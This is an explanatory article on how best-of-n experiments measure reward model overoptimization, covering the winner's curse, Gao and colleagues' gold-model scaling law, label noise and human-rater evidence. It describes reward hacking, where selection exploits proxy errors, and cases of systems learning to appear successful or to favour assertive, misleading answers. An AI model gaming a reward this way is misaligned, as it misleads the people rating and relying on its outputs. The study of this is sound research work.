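# How best-of-n experiments measure the decline of true quality, and whether the measurement decides which selection method looks robust

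## What does a best-of-n overoptimization experiment measure?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a scoring model rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is often effective. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web. Choosing the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained with reinforcement learning, and even choosing the best of four significantly improved human preference.

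The score is only an estimate of quality. As n grows, the highest score in the batch keeps rising, but the response with that score may eventually get worse. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An overoptimization experiment measures how the quality of the selected response changes with n.

Suppose a language model, called the base policy, is given the prompt "Explain to a patient why antibiotics do not help against a cold." It writes four responses in this order: a short correct answer, a fuller one that explains the difference between bacteria and viruses, a muddled one, and a long, well-organised, confident one that tells the patient antibiotics do work if taken early. A reward model, which is trained on preference comparisons to give a response a numerical score, rates them 1.1, 2.0, 0.3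 and 2.6. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring response, which is the good explanation if the base policy writes only the first two responses but the dangerous one if it writes all four.

The proxy is the score that the selection rule uses. True quality is what the experimenter wants the response to have, here something like leaving the patient correctly informed. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so each experiment uses a gold scorer in its place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model; other experiments use human raters, a language model acting as judge, or an answer key. The experiment therefore records the gold score of the selected responses, which is evidence about true quality only as far as the gold scorer tracks it. OpenAI concedes that even human preferences can miss what people care about.

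### The winner's curse

Even a proxy that is right on average overstates the quality of the response it selects. In an auction where every bidder estimates the worth of the same item, the winner tends to be someone who overestimated it and so pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-n. A response can win because it is good or because the proxy overrated it, and sampling more responses makes a large overestimate more likely.

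Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, every option is worth exactly zero and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, all of it error (figures reprinted in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). Errors that the options share do less harm. If a reward model overrates every response to the antibiotics prompt by the same amount, the ranking does not change.

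Real candidates differ in quality, so selection does raise true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues derive that the gain in proxy score then divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, which here means equally. The response with the highest proxy score out of two, four and ten is on average 0.80, 1.46 and 2.18 above the mean in proxy score, and 0.40, 0.73 and 1.09 above it in true quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an equivalent result, that when a procedure picks the best-measured of several proposed changes, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the measured gain.

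True quality rises by only half the predicted gain at every n, but it keeps rising, because this kind of noise can flatten the curve but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so they concluded that there was another cause, and they attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and strong selection will then pick answers far past the point where extra length helps.

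### A worked example of a fall

For quality to fall, errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. A small example shows how few of them it takes.

Let u be the percentile of a response's proxy score among all responses the base policy could give to a prompt, written as a number between 0 and 1. A random response is equally likely to have any value of u. Suppose true quality equals u up to 0.95 and is 0 above that. The proxy then ranks the bottom 95% of responses correctly, but the top 5% are confident, wrong answers with no value.

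The chance that all n responses have a percentile below u is u^n, so the highest percentile has density n·u^(n−1). Multiplying this by true quality and integrating from 0 to 0.95 gives the expected quality of the selected response:

n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1)

| n | Average proxy percentile of the selected response | Chance that it comes from the worthless top 5% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
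| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |

A larger batch is better as long as it contains no response from the top 5%. But whenever it contains one, best-of-n selects a response from that group, and the chance of this grows with n until it outweighs the benefit of a larger batch.

Three readings describe the curve. The peak n, the number of candidates at which quality is highest, is 4. The peak height is 0.62, a gain of 0.17 over a single random response. The later fall, from the peak to n = 16, is 0.23, and from n = 14 onwards the selected response is on average worse than a random one. The curve is very flat near its peak, with quality at n = 3 and n = 5 within 0.01 of the maximum. A modest measurement error could therefore shift the apparent peak n by one or two while hardly affecting the peak height.

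An ordinary accuracy test would give little warning of this. The proxy in the example ranks the better of two random responses first about 90% of the time, yet best-of-16 does worse than no selection. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a larger n tests the extreme tail of the proxy more than its average ranking quality.

### When the curve can turn down

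Gui and colleagues also give the exact condition for a decline. The expected quality of best-of-n is a weighted average of the mean true quality at each score percentile within a prompt, and the weight moves towards the top percentiles as n increases. Quality can therefore decline with n only if mean true quality falls as the score percentile rises in the upper tail. Only the ranking of responses matters, so changing the reward model's scores without changing their order has no effect. In candidate pools from several domains with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues found that failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation.

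Whether noise only flattens the curve depends on how large the rare errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors that are independent of true quality. If very large errors are rare enough (a light tail), stronger selection on the proxy keeps raising true quality. If they are common enough (a heavy tail), the very highest scores come almost entirely from error, and true quality falls back to the base policy's average. Gui and colleagues place Laplace-distributed errors between these cases, with true quality reaching a plateau. Independent noise can therefore produce a peak followed by a fall, but it cannot make the selected response worse on average than a random draw, because a better response is still at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given high score. The 5% example does drop below that level, which is possible because its errors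 depend on which response is being scored. Gui and colleagues find that the same can happen with normally distributed errors if they vary most among poor responses.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also thought that a reward model's error is probably not independent of true quality in practice. If true quality falls, the more likely cause is therefore error that depends on the content of the response.

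Where answers are simply right or wrong, there is a more concrete version of the same mechanism. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct response and the top-scoring incorrect one. With normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when incorrect responses score lower on average but vary more. At small n the averages decide the contest, at large n the spread does. The two maxima draw level at roughly

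n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

With a difference in means of 1 and a difference in standard deviations of 0.4, the formula gives about 23 candidates as a rough estimate of where true quality peaks and begins to decline. In most of the settings examined, real reward models showed the risky combination, with higher average scores for correct responses but a wider spread of scores for incorrect ones.

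Expected true quality under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, so it may have more than one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true quality, which is too broad. The theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, as in the 5% example. But suppose quality is 1 below the 40th percentile, 0 from there to the 90th, 1 again up to the 99.9th, and 0 above. Best-of-n then averages 0.50 at n = 1, 0.33 at n = 3, 0.93 at n = 32 and 0.37 at n = 1,000. An experiment that stopped at n = 32 would show quality falling and then recovering, but not the later decline.

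### What a robust selection method should change

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) distinguishes approaches to overoptimization that train a better reward model from those that keep the existing one and intervene when responses are sampled and chosen. A robust selection method is of the second kind. It is a rule for choosing among candidates that is meant to lose less true quality at large n than plain best-of-n.

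A deliberately crude rule, which returns the response with the second-highest score, illustrates this in the 5% example. Its average quality is 0.33, 0.59, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.47 at n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Compared with plain best-of-n, the peak moves from n = 4 to n = 10 and rises from 0.62 to 0.73. The crude rule is also better at n = 32, where plain best-of-n has fallen to 0.18, but it is worse at n = 2 and n = 4. Which rule looks better therefore depends on n, and a method can delay the peak, raise it or soften the fall after it without doing all three.

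Khalaf and colleagues tested a more serious alternative, soft best-of-n, in a setting close to the 5% example. Soft best-of-n picks a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and set true quality equal to the proxy score, except in a top slice where quality fell as the score rose. When that slice was the top 5%, a well-tuned version achieved about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. The tuning required a sample of true scores, which users of best-of-n normally lack.

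### Three choices behind every curve

In the worked example, true quality is known and responses are unlimited. Neither is true in a real experiment, and the experimenter has to decide three things before plotting a curve.

The measured decline depends first on the gold scorer. If it shares some of the proxy's errors, and also scores the long, confident answer about antibiotics highly, the measurements will understate the decline in true quality.

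The experiment also uses a candidate pool, a stored set of responses to each prompt from which the experimenter computes the results for every n, instead of generating a new batch for each. Yano and colleagues stored 10,000 responses per problem, drew n of them at random, recorded whether the top-scoring one was correct, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. OpenAI describes a more efficient estimator that covers every possible subset of size n at once by weighting each response according to its rank under the proxy. With either procedure, the pool limits which mistakes can be selected. If the base policy never writes a particular confident wrong answer, that answer can't be selected, even if the reward model would score it highly.

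The last choice is the horizontal axis. Many papers plot quality against n, the number of responses generated. Others use KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the base policy. A third option is the proxy score itself. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look very different when plotted against KL divergence but much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

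## How does a large reward model stand in for true quality?

People are the natural judges of a response, but an overoptimization experiment needs more judgements than researchers can afford to collect from them. The decline may be small, so detecting it takes many judgements, and tracing a curve means repeating the measurement at many values of n for many proxies. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with one large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and recorded how it scored the responses that the smaller ones selected.

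### From a gold model to a curve

The gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. For the base policy, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human-written demonstrations, using 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. The base policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons without new human labelling.

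Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained the proxies on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so even the largest was half the size of the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains why the sizes differ. Human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and a small proxy likewise cannot fully capture the preferences of a large gold model.

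The last step is to run best-of-n with each proxy and score the selected responses with the gold model. The average score over many prompts is one point on that proxy's curve.

The labels in this design are deterministic, so the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small its lead. Reward models normally use the difference in scores to estimate the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response, with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). A lead of 0.01 gives a probability just over 50% and a lead of 4 gives 98%, but deterministic labels record both as wins. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random with these probabilities, and the results were noisier.

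Reward scores have no natural zero, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change how responses compare. To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the base policy's average is 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The gold curve then starts at zero and shows the gain over an average response in standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues also recalibrated the proxies. A proxy trained only on which response won gives probabilities that do not reflect how confident the gold model was. To correct this, they multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set. Rescaling does not change which responses best-of-n selects, but it makes the proxy curve steeper or flatter, so the visible gap between the proxy and gold curves depends partly on the constant.

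### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against KL divergence, which for best-of-n they calculated directly from n as log n − (n−1)/n, using the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold scores:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the average gold score of the selected responses. The coefficient α is the slope at the start of the curve, β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards, and both depend on the proxy.

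The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which is at d = α/(2β). Substituting this value into the formula gives the peak's height, α/(2β) × (α − α/2) = α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum gold score.) Beyond the peak, the curve falls symmetrically and returns to zero at d = α/β.

The scale d is convenient because a gain from selection should be roughly proportional to it. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and KL divergence grows roughly as log n. The proxy's own score also rises roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which the score's slope exceeds α to the winner's curse, and β mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data.

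The table shows the law for invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score rises quickly and then falls slowly as n grows. Sampling ten responses achieves 83% of the possible gain. Going from 147 responses to 1,000 loses only 5% of it, and n would have to reach about 24 million before the selected response was as bad as an average one. An experiment therefore needs a very large n to measure much of the decline, unless the proxy is so poor that the gold score peaks early.

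Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that it extrapolated well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have adjusted the formula to suit the new results. But the sixtyfold increase in n raises d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is shorter than it sounds. The formula also can't hold for arbitrarily large n, because its predicted gold score goes to minus infinity, whereas the actual average can't fall below the score of the worst response the base policy could write.

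The proxy scores were harder to fit. They looked roughly linear in d, but they curve slightly, so a straight line fitted poorly and predictions from small n were too low at larger n. This limits the law's practical use, because someone who runs best-of-n without a gold scorer has only the proxy scores and can't use the law to find the peak from them.

### Larger proxies and more data

With the base policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for different proxy sizes. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which for a given α means a later and higher peak. Changing the size of the base policy hardly affected the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

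More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced the decline, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. More passes through the same data did not help. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error, is 0.693 for a coin flip. It was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold. This finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they thought it might be an artefact of their setup.

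They found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer one for the height of the peak. The peak gain in gold score was linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold scorer has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

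The argument behind the formula is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the simplified model the labels carry no information about the quality of any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M responses is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so no way of using the labels can gain more than that. Extra data therefore helps little. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

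The evidence that peak gain grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M for 99.0%, and the difference is not statistically significant. For the two larger sizes, √(log M) fit significantly better when the labels were free of noise. A single smooth curve fits from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the threshold near 2,000 was specific to Gao and colleagues' setup.

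Validation loss, measured on held-out comparisons, can't be relied on to show which of two similar proxies will stand up better to selection. Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same validation loss to be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste and colleagues found that this did not hold among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The five losses were close together, so validation loss may still separate very good proxies from very bad ones.

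Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a related result in training, where a model learns from the proxy's verdicts instead of having its responses filtered. They used language models as proxies to train other models to write stories. Proxies that wrote out their reasoning before a verdict matched the gold model's labels more often than proxies that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with the proxies that answered at once led to a higher peak in gold-rated quality. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

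### What the gold model makes possible and what it hides

A gold model can score every response in a candidate pool, and it gives the same response the same score each time. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with both the proxy and the gold model. This took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. People could not feasibly rate 12.5 million responses. Because every response already has a gold score, an experimenter can later test a new proxy or selection rule on the same responses.

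The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. It captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raters may choose responses that only appear to do what they asked. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the gold model has also learned to reward appearances, a proxy that copies it will seem to be improving.

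An example from the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has 12 million parameters. At n = 10, the selected response is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it is a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score has risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score has dropped to −0.34. This is the overoptimization the experiment is meant to detect. At n = 30,000, the selected response is about potholes damaging vehicles, which doesn't solve the riddle either but has a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Gao and colleagues warn that scores for single prompts are much less regular than the averages, but the pothole response still counts as an improvement on "A sponge" in those averages.

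The proxy and gold models may share errors, which would hide part of the decline. Gao and colleagues' models all used the GPT-3 architecture, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real raters. The measurement could also overstate the decline. If the gold model has a quirk that people don't share and the proxy fails to copy it, the gold score may fall where a person would see no loss.

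Checking the gold model against human judgements only partly validates it. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They point out that this shows agreement on stories written by people, not on what a model writes after optimization against a proxy. Overoptimization experiments depend on the gold model's judgement of those unusual responses.

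### Using label noise to make the decline visible

Coste and colleagues reproduced the experiment with openly available models. Their base policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, all from the Pythia family. The gold scorer was an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. As proxy size or the amount of data changed, gold scores followed a trend similar to the one Gao and colleagues found. Since none of the models came from OpenAI, this is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to that company's models.

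Coste and colleagues made one important change in this reproduction, deliberately mislabelling 25% of the comparisons before training the proxies. They say they did this to highlight overoptimization, which they had found difficult to observe at the values of n they could reach. Their largest n was 12,500, or 8.4 nats, compared with Gao and colleagues' 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their difficulty observing overoptimization suggests that with 46,000 clean comparisons the decline can be too weak or too late to matter to anyone who draws a few dozen responses. It does not show that proxies trained on clean labels are safe, because, as Gui and colleagues note, a curve that is still rising at the end of a candidate pool may fall at some larger n.

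Noise makes the decline easier to observe because it worsens the proxy, and true quality tends to peak at a smaller n when the proxy is worse. If noise halved α in the example above and left β unchanged, the peak would move from n = 147 to about n = 6, and its height would drop from 1.00 to 0.25. The decline after the peak would then be easy to see with a modest pool. An experimenter who adds noise is therefore partly choosing where the decline begins, before comparing any selection methods.

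Human raters disagree, which is a better justification for label noise than convenience. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75%. Two raters who each gave the wrong label a quarter of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 62.5% of pairs, near the lower end of that range. There was also a precedent for using noise to reproduce overoptimization. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that replaces human raters with simulated ones, Dubois and colleagues found strong overoptimization with human labels, and their simulated raters reproduced it only when their judgements varied. The effect was strongest with 13 different simulated raters plus random label noise, but it also seemed to occur with noise alone. Gao and colleagues' deterministic labels may therefore understate the decline that real preference data would cause.

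Random mislabelling, however, is a crude imitation of disagreement, because people disagree mostly about close calls, while a random flip is as likely to reverse an obvious comparison as a close one. Aouad and colleagues made the noise more realistic by drawing each label with the probability implied by the gold scores, so that most errors fell on nearly equal pairs. These labels differed from the deterministic ones in 33.6% of cases. The peak gain still grew slowly with the amount of data, though the fit was slightly looser.

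### Do later experiments show the same curve?

Later experiments support the general shape more than the exact formula. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results with WebGPT. Coste and colleagues reproduced the pattern qualitatively but did not estimate α and β again. Aouad and colleagues come closest in scale, but they analyse the height of the peak and do not refit the law or report how far the gold score falls afterwards. Their theory puts an upper bound on the gain, which is consistent with either a plateau or a fall. The evidence that the law describes the decline under best-of-n therefore comes mainly from the original measurements.

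Gold scores fall more clearly when a model is trained against the proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues with reinforcement learning. In the first round, the average gold score dropped below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. Best-of-n would need around e^201 responses to move that far from the base policy, so this fall lies well outside its range. Retraining the proxy with new gold labels on the trained model's responses made the decline smaller in later rounds but did not remove it. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, one model's rating by the gold scorer, on the Elo scale used in chess, rose to 803 during training and then fell to 501.

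Wolf and colleagues also question whether average scores are enough. They compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the two drifted apart again at high KL divergence in every round, including later ones where the averages had moved closer together. A curve of average gold scores can therefore fail to show disagreement among the highest-scoring responses, which best-of-n selects.

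## What do human raters show about the decline?

Human raters have clearly seen quality fall when reinforcement learning optimizes a model heavily against a reward model. There is much less evidence of a fall under best-of-n. Raters saw one when the proxy was a crude word-overlap measure, but no experiment has precisely measured a fall with a trained reward model as the proxy.

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, asked people to judge long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers judged responses to everyday instructions. In all three, raters saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. Their choices give a win rate, the share of comparisons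 a model wins against a fixed baseline.

| Experiment | Values of n | Baseline | Human comparisons | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Up to 2,048 | Summaries by the posts' own authors | Not given per point | Early peak with word overlap as proxy; later and higher with reward models | Rose, then fell |
| Nakano and colleagues | 4, 16, 64 | Base policy | About 5,500 for all evaluation | 68% at n = 64, no fall reported | 58% |
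| *AlpacaFarm* | Up to 1,024 | Davinci003, an OpenAI model | 805 per model | 51%, against 44% for the base policy | 55% at its best, with a fall after the peak |

### Where raters saw a fall

The clearest decline in human ratings comes from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against one reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The range of optimization was extreme, with one model 250 nats from the base policy, while the models the researchers finally recommended had moved 14 and 18.

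Their best-of-n test went up to n = 2,048, or about 6.6 nats. They compared three reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The ROUGE curve peaked sooner and at a substantially lower win rate, and it seemed to degrade much faster afterwards. This suggests that the reward-model curves also turn down eventually, but the researchers don't report how far they fall. ROUGE was a weak proxy to begin with. It matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by ordinary fine-tuned models, and on about 50%, no better than chance, once human feedback had improved the summaries.

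Best-of-n would probably show the same decline as reinforcement learning if it could reach the same proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods produced summaries of similar human-rated quality at the same average proxy score, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. With a good reward model, best-of-n may need far more than 2,048 samples to reach those scores.

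WebGPT stopped much earlier, at n = 64, about 3.2 nats from the base policy. Its best-of-64 answers beat single answers in 68% of comparisons, and Nakano and colleagues report no fall up to that point. They suggest that best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning partly because most of the reward model's training data came from the base policy and from best-of-n, so the data already included the kind of answers that best-of-n selects. They also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and found that it predicted human preference well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate that preference at larger n, as selection began to exploit its errors too.

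In *AlpacaFarm*, human win rates rose and then fell as the proxy score increased, but the chart showing this combines reinforcement learning, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on best-of-n outputs. Reinforcement learning typically peaked very early in a run of 390 steps. For best-of-n, one table gives a human win rate of 50.7% for n = 1,024, and another lists 51% for n = 16 as the best result outside reinforcement learning. These may be the same measurement with n labelled differently, so they are not evidence of a plateau.

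More recent work with human ratings covers only weak selection. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses existing ratings of summaries and translations to predict how human-rated quality responds to selection. It selects from a fixed set of items pooled across prompts. At n = 64, the median KL divergence was only 1.3 nats for the human-rated summaries and 1.1 for the translations, about what best-of-8 reaches with fresh responses. Such data would not show a decline that begins at hundreds of samples.

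### Simulated raters who were too consistent

*AlpacaFarm*'s simulated raters reproduced the human decline only when their judgements varied. GPT-4 with a single prompt did not reproduce it, even though it agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). When GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the final judgements, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning. Human raters had put reinforcement learning ahead, by 55% to 51%.

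Dubois and colleagues built the 13 varied raters from three language models, using different prompts, and told one rater to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. For the training labels, they also flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random. They measured variability as how often one verdict differed from the majority of other verdicts from the same source. This was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt. For the 13 raters, it was 0.26 without the random flips and 0.43 with them. A simulated rater can therefore match people's majority verdicts well and still fail to reproduce the decline, because its verdicts vary less than theirs.

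They attribute the difference partly to inconsistent labels, which produce a worse reward model. But the comparison changed both the labels used to train the proxy and the judge that scored the results. A GPT-4 judge may make the same errors as a proxy trained on GPT-4 labels, so its scores may not show a decline that people would see.

Human raters also compared two models trained with reinforcement learning, one on GPT-4's labels and one on the varied, noisy labels, against Davinci003. The GPT-4-trained model won 50% of comparisons and the model trained on noisy labels won 43%, slightly below the 44% won by the model they both started from. GPT-4's consistent labels therefore led to a better model by human judgement too, and the favourable result was not only due to a lenient judge. However, the test compared only one version of each model, so it doesn't show whether people would have seen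 the GPT-4-trained model get worse with further training.

### Why human curves have so few points

Small differences in win rate take a great many comparisons to detect. Suppose the true win rate is 52% and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of comparisons required is

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

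The factor 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The resulting sample covers one point on one curve, and collecting it would cost about $1,500 at *AlpacaFarm*'s rate of $242 for 805 comparisons. A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes because raters had to check claims against references, so the same point would take more than 800 hours of work. It would also use most of the 5,500 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues set aside for evaluation in the whole project.

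Measuring a decline takes more comparisons, because it involves two points. Detecting a fall in win rate from 54% to 52% against the same baseline takes about 9,800 comparisons at each value of n. Showing raters the two selected responses side by side is more efficient, but the differences may be very small. In the invented example of Gao and colleagues' law, going from n = 147 to n = 1,000 lowered the gold score by about 0.05. If gold scores at each n are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the response selected at n = 147 would win only about 51.3% of direct comparisons, and detecting that difference would take more than 11,000 comparisons.

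Disagreement among raters means that even more comparisons are needed. If raters choose the worse response a quarter of the time at random, a true win rate of 54% shows up as 52%. That halves the margin over 50%, which roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. The problem may be worst for heavily optimized responses. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed on 71% of pairs from a fine-tuned model but only 60% of pairs from a model trained with human feedback, though the second figure has a standard error of 6 points.

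With 805 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points, so an experiment of *AlpacaFarm*'s size can reliably detect a win rate that differs from 50% by about 5 points. This is enough to rank methods that differ a lot, but not to find the n at which the win rate peaks when the curve is nearly flat around its maximum.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it becomes less sensitive to changes in quality as the tested model pulls ahead of the baseline. On WebGPT's reward scale, a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, two points to 88%, three to 95% and four to 98%. A one-point fall in quality therefore lowers the win rate by 23 percentage points if the model starts one point ahead, but by only 3 if it starts four points ahead, which makes the curve look almost flat.

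An experimenter can avoid saturation by choosing a baseline about as good as the responses under test, as the three experiments mostly did. Even at WebGPT's 68% win rate, a small change in quality moves the win rate about 87% as much as it would at 50%, so saturation is not the main reason the human best-of-n curves show so little decline. It would matter more in an experiment that kept a weak baseline while testing much stronger models.

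A win rate also ignores how much better or worse a response is. If best-of-n returns a slightly better answer to 95 of 100 prompts and a dangerous one to the other five, it wins 95% of comparisons, even though average quality may have fallen. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, among methods that only sample from the base policy and score the results, best-of-n is close to the best possible for win rate but not for expected reward. The paper's argument that win rate is often the more natural goal is less convincing where rare, severe errors are the main concern.

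### Are raters themselves a proxy?

People can misjudge responses too, so human approval is only an estimate of true quality. In the earlier antibiotics example, a rater without medical knowledge might well prefer the long, confident but wrong answer.

Combining several raters' verdicts reduces some of the random error. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This doesn't correct errors that the raters share. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, points out that raters may all agree and be mistaken, or may be answering a slightly different question from the one intended. This had happened in an earlier summarization project by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), where the raters judged the model's summaries good but the researchers judged them fairly poor. Stiennon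 and colleagues responded by training raters closely and monitoring their agreement throughout.

Length is a likely source of shared error. Crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. Longer answers may be more useful, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but a win rate can't separate added substance from added length. In the summarization experiment, the researchers adjusted for length and found that it explained about a third of their larger model's advantage from human feedback over ordinary fine-tuning.

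Confidence can mislead raters more directly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of outputs and asked people to mark errors and rate quality. Raters preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement of errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model disproportionately more assertive. If so, a proxy trained on these preferences would select for assertive outputs, and that assertiveness would mislead the raters who later check them.

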